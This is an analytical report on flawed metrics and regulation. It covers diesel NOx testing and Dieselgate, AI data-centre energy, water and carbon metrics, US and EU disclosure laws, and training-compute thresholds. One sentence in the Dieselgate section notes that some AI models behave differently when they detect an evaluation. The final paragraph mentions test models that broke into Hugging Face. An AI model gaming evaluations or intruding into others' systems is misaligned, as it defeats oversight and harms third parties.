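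Most European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and petrol cost drivers about 20% more per litre. By 2008, 14 EU countries also taxed cars according to their official carbon dioxide emissions. Ciccone found in *Environmental effects of a vehicle tax reform* that when Norway adopted such a tax in 2007, the average new car's carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 7.5 grams per kilometre within the year and diesel's market share rose by about 20 percentage points. Ireland made a similar change in 2008. *Co-benefits?* (2013) projected that by 2020 the Irish tax would reduce carbon dioxide emissions from private cars by 7% and leave their nitrogen oxide emissions 28% higher than they would be without it.

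The EU also allowed diesel cars to emit more NOx than petrol cars. Its first standard, Euro 1, set the same limits for both in 1992. Four years later, Euro 2 let diesels emit 40% more NOx and unburnt fuel combined, and from Euro 3 to Euro 5 their NOx limit was about three times the petrol limit.

The carbon agreement made it harder for governments to correct this. ACEA's president had asked for "no negative measures against diesel-fuelled cars". The final text referred more vaguely to the "unhampered diffusion" of fuel-efficient technology, but the Commission agreed to review the industry's commitment if national taxes interfered with it. A country that taxed diesels because of their health effects therefore risked giving carmakers a reason to reopen the carbon target.

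### Limits that held in the laboratory

Even the lenient NOx limits would have reduced pollution considerably if cars had met them on the road. The official test, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted just under twenty minutes and followed the same sequence of speeds every time, on rollers in a laboratory kept at a mild temperature. Engineers who knew the sequence could set the NOx controls to work well under those conditions and less well outside them.

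In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised the emissions test and switched on the full emission controls for it. Some AI models similarly behave differently when they detect an evaluation. But *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of the excess NOx from diesels worldwide to the certification rules, which legally allowed higher emissions in normal driving.

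Governments also used laboratory results to calculate national NOx totals, so the error spread to the figures officials used to check their own progress. Cames and Helmers argue that official data understated diesel NOx by a factor of up to 20.

In 2010, 34% of 489 German monitoring stations recorded average nitrogen dioxide levels above the EU's legal limit for outdoor air. *Efficacy of Recent Emissions Controls on Road Vehicles in Europe* (Harrison and Beddows, 2017) found little change in nitrogen dioxide in Britain and France between 1995 and 2015, although fine particles had declined appreciably since 2010 or 2011 as more diesels carried particle filters. Nitrogen oxides were therefore being measured, but the air-quality limit applied to governments, while carmakers only had to pass the laboratory test.

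### Taking the instruments onto the road

Engineers can measure a car's emissions in traffic by putting gas analysers in the boot and connecting them to the exhaust pipe. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, asked a team at West Virginia University to use this method to test European diesels sold in America. The team learned of the request in November 2012 and received about $69,000 for the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

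Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three cars on set routes in California that covered a range of driving conditions. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two of the three went through laboratory tests at the California air regulator. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

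A test of three cars was too small to establish whether the problem extended beyond Volkswagen. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesels, covering 6,400 kilometres. Anenberg and colleagues later drew on more than 30 studies of thousands of vehicles, and estimated that diesel cars and vans in real use emitted 3.2 times their NOx limit if certified to the Euro 4 standard and 5.7 times if certified to Euro 6.

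Newer diesels appear to have emitted less nitrogen oxides than older ones, even though they exceeded their limit by a larger multiple. The limit for diesel cars fell by 68%, from 250 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 4 to 80 under Euro 6, and the estimates imply that real emissions fell by 43%, from about 800 milligrams to about 460. Tighter standards reduced emissions even with a poor test, but by much less than the official figures suggested.

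British courts are still deciding how much of the gap was unlawful. In July 2026 a High Court judge in London rejected most of the main accusations against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan after a trial covering 20 sample vehicles (Digi.no, *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*). She found some breaches, but Mercedes has since argued that buyers of the affected cars lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, most of it in the United States.

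### What the extra NOx cost

Anenberg and colleagues compared real NOx emissions from diesel vehicles in 11 large markets with a hypothetical case in which every diesel met its NOx limit. The excess was 4.6 million tonnes in 2015. Using models of the atmosphere and of health risks, they estimated that it caused about 38,000 premature deaths worldwide, with a 95% confidence interval of 23,000 to 47,000. Fine particles that form from NOx accounted for more than 80% of the health impact.

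In the EU, cars and vans caused six in ten of the deaths from excess diesel NOx, while trucks and buses did more of the damage everywhere else, according to ICCT (2017). A separate study, which the campaign group Transport & Environment cites, attributes more than 4,500 deaths a year in Europe to diesel cars' excess emissions. Volkswagen's fraud in America was far smaller in scale. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance*, estimated that a year's driving by the non-compliant cars there would cause 5 to 50 premature deaths.

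These estimates of excess emissions leave out the NOx that the limits permitted, including the extra allowance for diesels. They therefore understate the harm to health from choosing diesel over petrol.

The diesel boom did little to help the climate. Helmers, Leitao and colleagues compared actual emissions with a scenario in which diesel sales had stayed at the low levels of the early 1990s, and found a difference of only 0.4% in carbon dioxide equivalent. Cames and Helmers argue that the boom probably warmed the climate, because soot absorbs sunlight. They calculate that soot from a typical diesel sold between 1995 and 2003 had the warming effect of about 38 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, roughly three times the car's official carbon advantage. But they assume that the car emitted all the soot the law allowed, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an average.

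In the published version of his study, Linn (2019) estimates that the harm from extra NOx and particles roughly cancelled the benefit of the carbon dioxide cuts from Europe's carbon-based car taxes. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, that puts the taxes near the point where rewarding progress on the measured harm stops doing any net good. The mechanism differs from the model's, though, because each buyer who switched from petrol to diesel cut carbon dioxide and raised NOx at the same time, without carmakers having to move staff from NOx to carbon.

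### How much the carbon figure was to blame

Norway offers the best evidence that the carbon figure itself mattered. It has no large car industry to protect, and diesel's share jumped in the year the tax changed. But diesel sales had already been rising quickly since about 2005.

Across 15 EU countries the effect was weaker. Gerlagh and co-authors estimate that tying registration taxes more closely to carbon emissions raised diesel's share of new cars by 6.5 percentage points and cut the average new car's emissions by 1.3%. Diesel's share had risen by at least 29 points since 1995, so these taxes would explain less than a quarter of the increase.

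The tax advantage for diesel fuel is older than the carbon targets. By the late 1980s governments were keeping diesel cheap to protect road hauliers, when few private cars used it. In 1985 the French government assured Peugeot that diesel taxes would be lower before the company committed to diesel engines. Oil refiners also needed new customers for the part of each barrel that had been sold as heating oil, which natural gas was replacing. Carbon emissions could not have justified the discount, because a tax on carbon alone would be higher for diesel than for petrol. Marrero, Rodríguez-López and González (2019), in *Car usage, CO2 emissions and fuel taxes in Europe*, calculate that it would be 1.83 cents on a litre of diesel and 1.60 on a litre of petrol.

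Marrero and colleagues estimate that fuel taxes and policies affecting car prices explain at most about 8% of the growth in diesels between 1999 and 2015. They attribute most of the growth to changing consumer tastes and to European carmakers becoming more efficient as they specialised in diesel. This explanation may understate the role of policy, because the carbon agreement and the lenient NOx limits gave carmakers reasons to specialise.

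That specialisation had commercial advantages. Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018) found in *Fuel taxation, emissions policy, and competitive advantage* that fuel taxes and weak NOx limits protected European carmakers as much as an import tariff two to three times the official rate would have. In an earlier version, *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (Miravete, Moral Rincón and Thurk, 2015), they had credited greenhouse gas policy with the spread of diesel and ruled out fuel taxes as the cause. Their change in emphasis suggests that the effects of fuel taxes and emissions policy are difficult to separate.

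Politicians knew about the trade-off. In 2002 the Commission acknowledged that NOx rules were much weaker for diesels and proposed letting countries tax diesel for private cars as heavily as petrol. The European Parliament rejected the plan because of its likely effect on the car industry. The Netherlands, citing air pollution, charged about €1,900 more to register a diesel and kept diesels to between 20% and 30% of new cars. Greece banned diesel cars from Athens and Thessaloniki for two decades. Japanese carmakers reduced carbon emissions faster than European carmakers, with petrol-electric hybrids that emitted very little NOx.

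A carbon target alone therefore did not force anyone to choose diesel. Industrial interests and old tax breaks probably led Europe to meet the target with diesel, and the carbon figure then gave governments a reason to add more incentives. A better NOx test would have made diesel more expensive, but the Parliament's vote suggests that better information alone would not have reversed the choice.

### Testing on the road

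Regulators had begun work on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. Almost all the organisations that supplied European data for ICCT's 2014 study belonged to the Commission group designing the road test. Since 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a real-driving emissions test with portable instruments, alongside a new and more realistic laboratory cycle. The road test initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

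Anenberg and colleagues expected the new test to reduce Euro 6 diesels' real emissions from 5.7 to 4 times the limit. Much of the remaining excess would come from driving that the test did not cover, such as cold starts and unusual temperatures. They projected that including those conditions and independently checking cars already in use would reduce emissions to 1.2 times the limit. If every region that follows EU rules adopted these stronger rules, they would prevent about 31,000 deaths worldwide in 2040. The team made these forecasts before carmakers had sold many cars under the new rules.

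Diesel's decline has since reduced the problem, though no test required that decline. Diesel's share of new cars fell sharply after 2016 and stood at 6.9% in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). The scandal, the cost of meeting stricter rules and competition from other technologies probably all contributed. New cars' average carbon dioxide emissions rose from 2017 to 2019 as diesel's share fell, then dropped sharply in 2020 as electric sales grew. Battery electric cars, which emit neither carbon dioxide nor NOx on the road, made up 23.4% of sales over the same ten months.

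## Energy, water and carbon figures for AI

Most published figures on AI's energy and water use are rates, like a car's official carbon figure in grams per kilometre, which stays the same when the owner drives twice as far. Data-centre operators report how much energy a building draws for each unit its computers use, and AI companies report how much a single prompt takes. To get a total, someone has to multiply the rate by the amount of computing, which companies often keep secret.

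Data centres, which handle email, banking and video as well as AI, use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) cites projections that this will more than double to 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The rest of the energy goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. A PUE of 1.30 means that overhead uses 30 units of energy for every 100 used by computing equipment, and a data centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.00. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres.

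Because PUE compares overhead with computing, an operator who replaces old servers with more efficient ones can get a worse score if the cooling load falls only a little. Leaving idle servers running can improve the score, since the energy they use counts as computing.

| | Computing | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Efficient servers | 80 | 28 | 108 | 1.35 |
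| Extra idle servers | 120 | 32 | 152 | 1.27 |

The first operator cuts total energy use by 17% and reports a worse ratio. The second uses 17% more and reports a better one.

The EU plans to grade data centres on this ratio from A to G. In the European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), class C covers ratios above 1.25 and up to 1.35, so all three buildings in the table would get a C. If the first operator's overhead had fallen only to 29, the building would have dropped to a D despite using 16% less energy. The Uptime Institute objected in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the scheme does not address the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission may add indicators for that equipment after a review due by the end of 2028.

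The position of the meter also affects the score. A later draft moved the measurement of computing energy from the power distribution unit to the server rack. This should worsen scores slightly, because electricity lost between the two points would no longer count as computing energy, although Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) expects the change to improve them.

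The second grade on the European label is for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of fresh water a data centre takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing. A data centre with a WUE above 1.0 gets a G. Google's average in 2024 was 1.15, excluding water it returned after use, which the European measure would include. On its worldwide averages, Google would get an A for energy and a G for water. The two grades are linked because cooling a building by evaporating water uses less electricity than other methods.

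Peters (2026), in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, presents the technology industry's argument that operators seeking a better water grade could use more energy and emit more carbon. The industry also objects that the scheme applies the same limits in Finland and southern Spain. Both objections have some merit, though showing the two grades side by side at least lets readers see the trade-off. The March draft would explain local climate and water stress in a document accompanying every label, but neither would affect the grade, so a litre from a Spanish aquifer in a drought would count the same as a litre from a Finnish lake.

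### Energy per prompt

In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours in May of that year, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory supporting them used 0.06, and idle backup machines and data center overhead used about 0.02 each.

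Google included more in its figure than it had to. Many earlier studies counted only the AI chips, and Google's figure would have been 0.10 if it had done the same and used its most efficient sites. The figure still leaves out training, the internet connections outside Google's network, and users' own phones and computers. It also covers only text, so it doesn't apply to requests for video.

Companies differ so much in what they count that their figures are hard to compare. Two studies of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, produced figures that differed sixfold. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what those figures included.

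Water figures have the same problem. Google's 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers cooling at its data centres but leaves out the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity. Elsworth and colleagues contrast it with 45 millilitres for a response from the French company Mistral. But Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, a method that normally covers much more than cooling, so the gap is weak evidence of which company uses less water.

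In September 2026, Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond (Becker, 2026, *California data centers face water use disclosure rules as AI demand grows*). At the per-query figure he gave in 2025, 38,000 queries would use about 12 litres. If he assumed that an almond takes that much water, the comparison contains no new measurement, even though OpenAI's products had changed considerably since 2025.

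### From a prompt to a total

Readers also cannot calculate total energy use from Google's figure, because it is a median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the chatbot, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and pulls up the mean. That is reasonable for describing a typical user, but total energy use includes those prompts and has to be calculated by multiplying the mean by the number of prompts.

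Suppose a company runs a small model and a large one. In the second year, it makes the small model twice as efficient, more users choose the large one, and the number of prompts doubles.

| | Prompts | Small model | Large model | Median prompt | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 70% of prompts, 0.2 Wh each | 30%, 4 Wh each | 0.2 Wh | 134 MWh |
| Year 2 | 200 million | 55% of prompts, 0.1 Wh each | 45%, 4 Wh each | 0.1 Wh | 371 MWh |

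The company could truthfully announce that the energy used by its median prompt had halved, even though its total energy use had nearly tripled. If the number of prompts had not grown, the total would still have risen by 38% because of the shift towards the large model.

Google reported a much larger improvement, a 33-fold fall in median energy per prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies a median of about 8 watt-hours in 2024, more than twice the 3 watt-hours that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. Google's claim that its figure is well below many public estimates is true of 2025 but might not have been true a year earlier. Most of the fall came from changes to the models, and some of it may reflect a change in which model served the median prompt.

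No law required Google to publish the figure or reduce it. Electricity costs money, so a company has reason to use less of it per prompt whether or not it reports its use. It would therefore be wrong to credit disclosure for the improvement.

Google did not publish the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the chatbot's total energy use, but the company's overall electricity consumption rose between 2023 and 2024. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary chatbot questions account for little of the growth in data centres' consumption. At 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion prompts a day would draw a constant ten megawatts, which a single modest data centre could handle. If so, most of AI's demand comes from uses the figure leaves out, including training and prompts that use more energy than the median.

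### Two ways to count the same carbon

Companies usually divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes, following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from equipment the company owns or controls, such as a backup generator. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain and from the use of its products. For a data centre, scope 3 includes making the chips. Google attributes 0.023 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt to electricity and 0.010 grams to scopes 1 and 3.

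A company's reported emissions from electricity depend on which of two methods it uses. The location-based method applies the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method credits the company for clean power it has bought by contract, even if the electricity reaching its building comes from a gas plant. Google's electricity emissions in 2024 averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method. Google used the market-based method for its prompt figure. Under the location-based method, emissions from the electricity for the same prompt would be 0.083 grams, 3.6 times as much.

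One method can also show emissions rising when the other does not. The table below applies Google's averages to a hypothetical company whose consumption grows by a fifth.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100 GWh | 120 GWh | +20% |
| Location-based emissions | 36,600 tonnes | 41,400 tonnes | +13% |
| Market-based emissions | 13,500 tonnes | 11,280 tonnes | −16% |

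With these averages, if consumption grows by between about 6% and 44%, emissions rise under one method and fall under the other. Google stresses the market-based result and describes the fall in its scope 2 emissions as a "decoupling" of electricity use from emissions.

How far that decoupling reflects real emissions cuts depends on the contracts. If a purchase pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, it reduces emissions and the buyer deserves some credit. If it only transfers a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam, total emissions stay the same and some move to another company's accounts. The label in the EU's July draft would show both kinds of purchase. One indicator would accept certificates for power generated at any time, while a stricter one would require power from new plants, generated when the data centre uses it.

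### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption" and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The phrase does not specify whether it covers only training or also later use. Providers who don't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they report training energy in megawatt-hours but, for later use, only how much computation a benchmark task takes. A developer could not easily report more for a model that anyone can download, because it has no access to the electricity meters of the people who run it.

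According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's 2025 bill AB 222 focused on the energy used to train AI models. Rules for data centre buildings avoid having to choose between training and use, because a building's meter records the energy for both. But the meter also records the energy used by other services, such as email and video, so its readings don't show how much went to AI.

A 2023 EU directive required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report data, and a 2024 regulation standardised what they submit to a European database. On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme for data centres, which the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due by August 2027. They will be public, but specific data on each site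 will stay confidential, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

A data centre graded G can keep operating, since the scheme sets no minimum performance. Linklaters expects the grade to matter anyway, because lenders and public purchasers may use it. The Commission is also consulting on minimum standards until 14 December and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Of the regimes for data centres, this one comes closest to turning a metric into a rule, with reports first, then grades and perhaps limits. The sequence doesn't prove that the numbers caused the later steps, because the EU announced a planned rating scheme long before it had much data. If the minimum standards use PUE, they will also create a legal incentive based on a flawed ratio.

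### Water by the year and by the day

Annual water figures don't show peak daily use, which a town's water system must be able to supply. Data centres use more water in hot, dry weather, when other customers do too. A California Legislature analysis cites research finding that the ratio of peak to average use can be at least twice as high for data centres as for other large users. Suppose one data centre uses 100,000 litres every day, and another uses 730,000 litres on each of the 50 hottest days and none on the others. Both use 36.5 million litres a year and could have the same WUE, but the second needs pipes and pumps with more than seven times the capacity.

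Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed seven data-centre laws on 21 September 2026, two of which require disclosures about water use. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that AB 2469 bars local governments from approving a new or expanded data centre until the developer discloses its projected water use. AB 2619 (GovBuddy, *AB 2619*, 2026) requires operators of data centres of any size to tell their water supplier and their city or county where the water will come from. They must also estimate, under penalty of perjury, their use on the maximum day, in the maximum month and in an average year. But when operators renew their licence, they have to report only the previous year's use, so the city or county may never learn whether the peak estimates made before the data centre opened were accurate.

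Lawmakers narrowed the bills before passing them. The May version of AB 2619 also required figures for indirect water use, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Legislative Snapshot* (2026), but the final version does not. A third law, AB 1577, covers energy reporting. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) show that an early version included WUE and total water consumption and that later versions dropped both. Industry representatives had complained to GovTech that the bill could impose the same duties on mid-sized operators as on the largest ones. The final law exempts sites below ten megawatts, and the state will publish its data only as anonymous totals.

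New Jersey's law, signed on 27 August, applies to data centres of any size. Operators must report their energy use, water sources, and total and peak daily water use every six months (McKillop and McGowan, 2026, *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*). Only centres that receive state subsidies must report PUE and WUE, and the state will keep those two ratios confidential.

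Keeping the two ratios confidential may achieve nothing, because McKillop and McGowan read the law as requiring the state to publish each centre's main report. That report contains the centre's total energy use, computing energy and water use, from which anyone can calculate both ratios. However, Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, describes the public version as a summary and quotes campaigners who say that the law restricts access too much and that nobody will audit the reports. The first reports were due in late November, and the state has 30 days to publish them.

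In California, people who were already angry about data centres demanded a water metric. Newsom had vetoed a similar disclosure bill in 2025, citing the effect of rigid reporting requirements on businesses and consumers. By July 2026, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 63% worried about the environmental effects of building more. Oakley, Gilroy and Richmond had already passed moratoriums when Newsom signed the new laws. Public opposition probably did more to change his decision than new information about water, which the state still lacked.

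### Turbines and noise

Some data centres burn gas or diesel on site because the grid cannot supply them soon enough or might fail. On-site turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which Europe's carbon targets for cars also left out. PUE does not reflect these emissions because the ratio is the same whether the electricity comes from a turbine or a solar farm. Carbon accounts include the turbines' carbon dioxide but not their nitrogen oxides.

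AB 1577 requires operators to report how much fuel their generators burn (GovBuddy, *AB 1577*, 2026). That is enough to estimate carbon dioxide emissions well, because the carbon in the fuel determines them. Nitrogen oxide emissions depend on flame temperature and any equipment that cleans the exhaust, so two turbines that burn the same amount of gas can emit very different amounts. Because the state will publish only totals, a family living next to a turbine will not find that turbine in the data. The reporting requirements in the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), as introduced, went further by including each site's permitted emissions, the amounts its air permits allow.

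These permits matter more than the new reports. Air-quality law limited turbine pollution long before anyone proposed a metric for AI, so the harm is not strictly a blind spot. It may still go unaddressed if an operator runs turbines without the right permit or an agency is slow to enforce one, but a better AI metric would do little about either problem.

AB 1577 requires developers applying for a permit to forecast the average and maximum sound level at the loudest point on the property boundary, but it sets no noise limit. The forecast is in A-weighted decibels, which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. The figure can therefore understate how much a deep hum from cooling fans disturbs a neighbour's sleep. The law does not require operators to measure the sound after opening. Local officials may use the forecast when they decide on a permit, so it could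 lead to permit conditions in some towns but not others.

### Electricity bills

Residents worry at least as much about their electricity bills. A data centre may need new power lines and substations, and a utility can spread the cost over all its customers. Households see their bills each month, but there is no standard figure for how much of an increase comes from data centres.

Lawmakers acted on this concern without waiting for such a figure. Three of California's seven laws direct the state's utilities commission to set rates that make data centres pay for their grid connections and upgrades. The commission's study of how data centres affect other customers' bills was not due until January 2027. One of the three bills, SB 886, as it stood in May, included a fee for data centres that leave within 15 years or use less power than they projected, according to DLA Piper (2026). New Jersey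 passed its own rate law in the summer, before its reporting law.

On 16 September the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, although senators voted 57 to 43 in favour.

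The bills that would create environmental metrics have made much less progress. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report annually to the EPA on all their environmental effects. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The EPA, however, is trying to end most of its own greenhouse gas reporting. In late October, Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, under which companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report their energy and water use (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves both bills' prospects there.

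Lawmakers responded to household bills with duties to pay, but responded to energy and water use, which companies can meter precisely, mostly with duties to report. The rate laws still need numbers, because a regulator has to work out what a connection costs before charging for it, but the political decision came before the counting. This supports the view that priorities determine the metric, at least when a harm affects voters directly.

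### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

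Neither California nor New Jersey had published any data under its new reporting law by then. Residents could oppose a project without knowing its PUE or peak water use, and they did not have to agree on which harm was worst. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, a ban is a constraint rather than an incentive, so it prevents harms such as noise and water use without anyone having to measure each one.

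A ban also blocks efficient data centres that use recycled water along with wasteful ones, and a developer can often take the project elsewhere. More than three dozen New Jersey towns have voted to block data centres. Each can keep out turbines and noise, but if the developer builds elsewhere in the state, the state's total energy and water use may be no lower.

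## Training compute thresholds

The electricity needed to train an AI model depends heavily on its training compute. The EU and the American states that regulate the most advanced models base some duties on training compute, which they use as a rough guide to how much damage a model could do.

### Why regulators count operations

These rules target severe, large-scale harm, such as automated hacking. Nobody can observe that risk directly. Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures it more directly than compute does, but the tests are expensive and developers can't run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

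Heim and Koessler's argument for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if they fail or someone misuses them. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

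The practical advantages of training compute thresholds are easier to defend. A developer planning a training run that costs millions of dollars has to know how many chips it will need, so it can estimate the training compute before it starts. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the estimate without seeing the model's code or data. Training compute is also hard to manipulate, because cutting it usually produces a worse model, whereas a developer might hold down a benchmark score without changing much else about the model. And the threshold exempts small firms, because they can't afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic 2024 price and excluding staff and experiments.

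### Calculating the figure

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

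Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released later that year, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

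Both models are now historical examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for them. But the two models show that compute can be only loosely related to capability. DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, the threshold covered only the weaker model.

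The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate training compute from their hardware use. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At half the chips' peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

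Both methods need a rule for which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The AI Act uses the cumulative total. Under the guidelines, this includes fine-tuning and the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even if it later discards the data. The total excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

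The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Rapid growth in compute makes this error less important. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% error equals little more than two months' growth.

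### What each threshold triggers

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates |
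| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Controls on the most advanced models | Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force |
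| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Enacted |

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech well isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

The Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The higher threshold is a legal presumption that any model above 10^25 has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The duties continue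 while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's parameter count, the quality and size of its training data and its number of users. For a designated model, duties begin when the Commission notifies the developer, whereas crossing 10^25 triggers them automatically. A small but dangerous model is therefore not subject to these duties until the Commission identifies and designates it.

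Officials may have had little time to develop alternatives to the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that put a review of the threshold on the Commission's priority list and moved the criteria for systemic risk, along with energy reporting, down the agenda. If the Commission kept to that order, it put maintaining the existing metric ahead of developing alternatives.

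The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, which can include models it uses internally if they are essential to a service or affect people's rights. The Act's definition excludes models still in research or development. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Illinois's law, by contrast, names development as a trigger, and California's counts compute from later retraining towards the total. Developers know the compute figure before training begins, which is one of the main advantages of using compute as a metric, but this helps regulators less if the duties depend on release.

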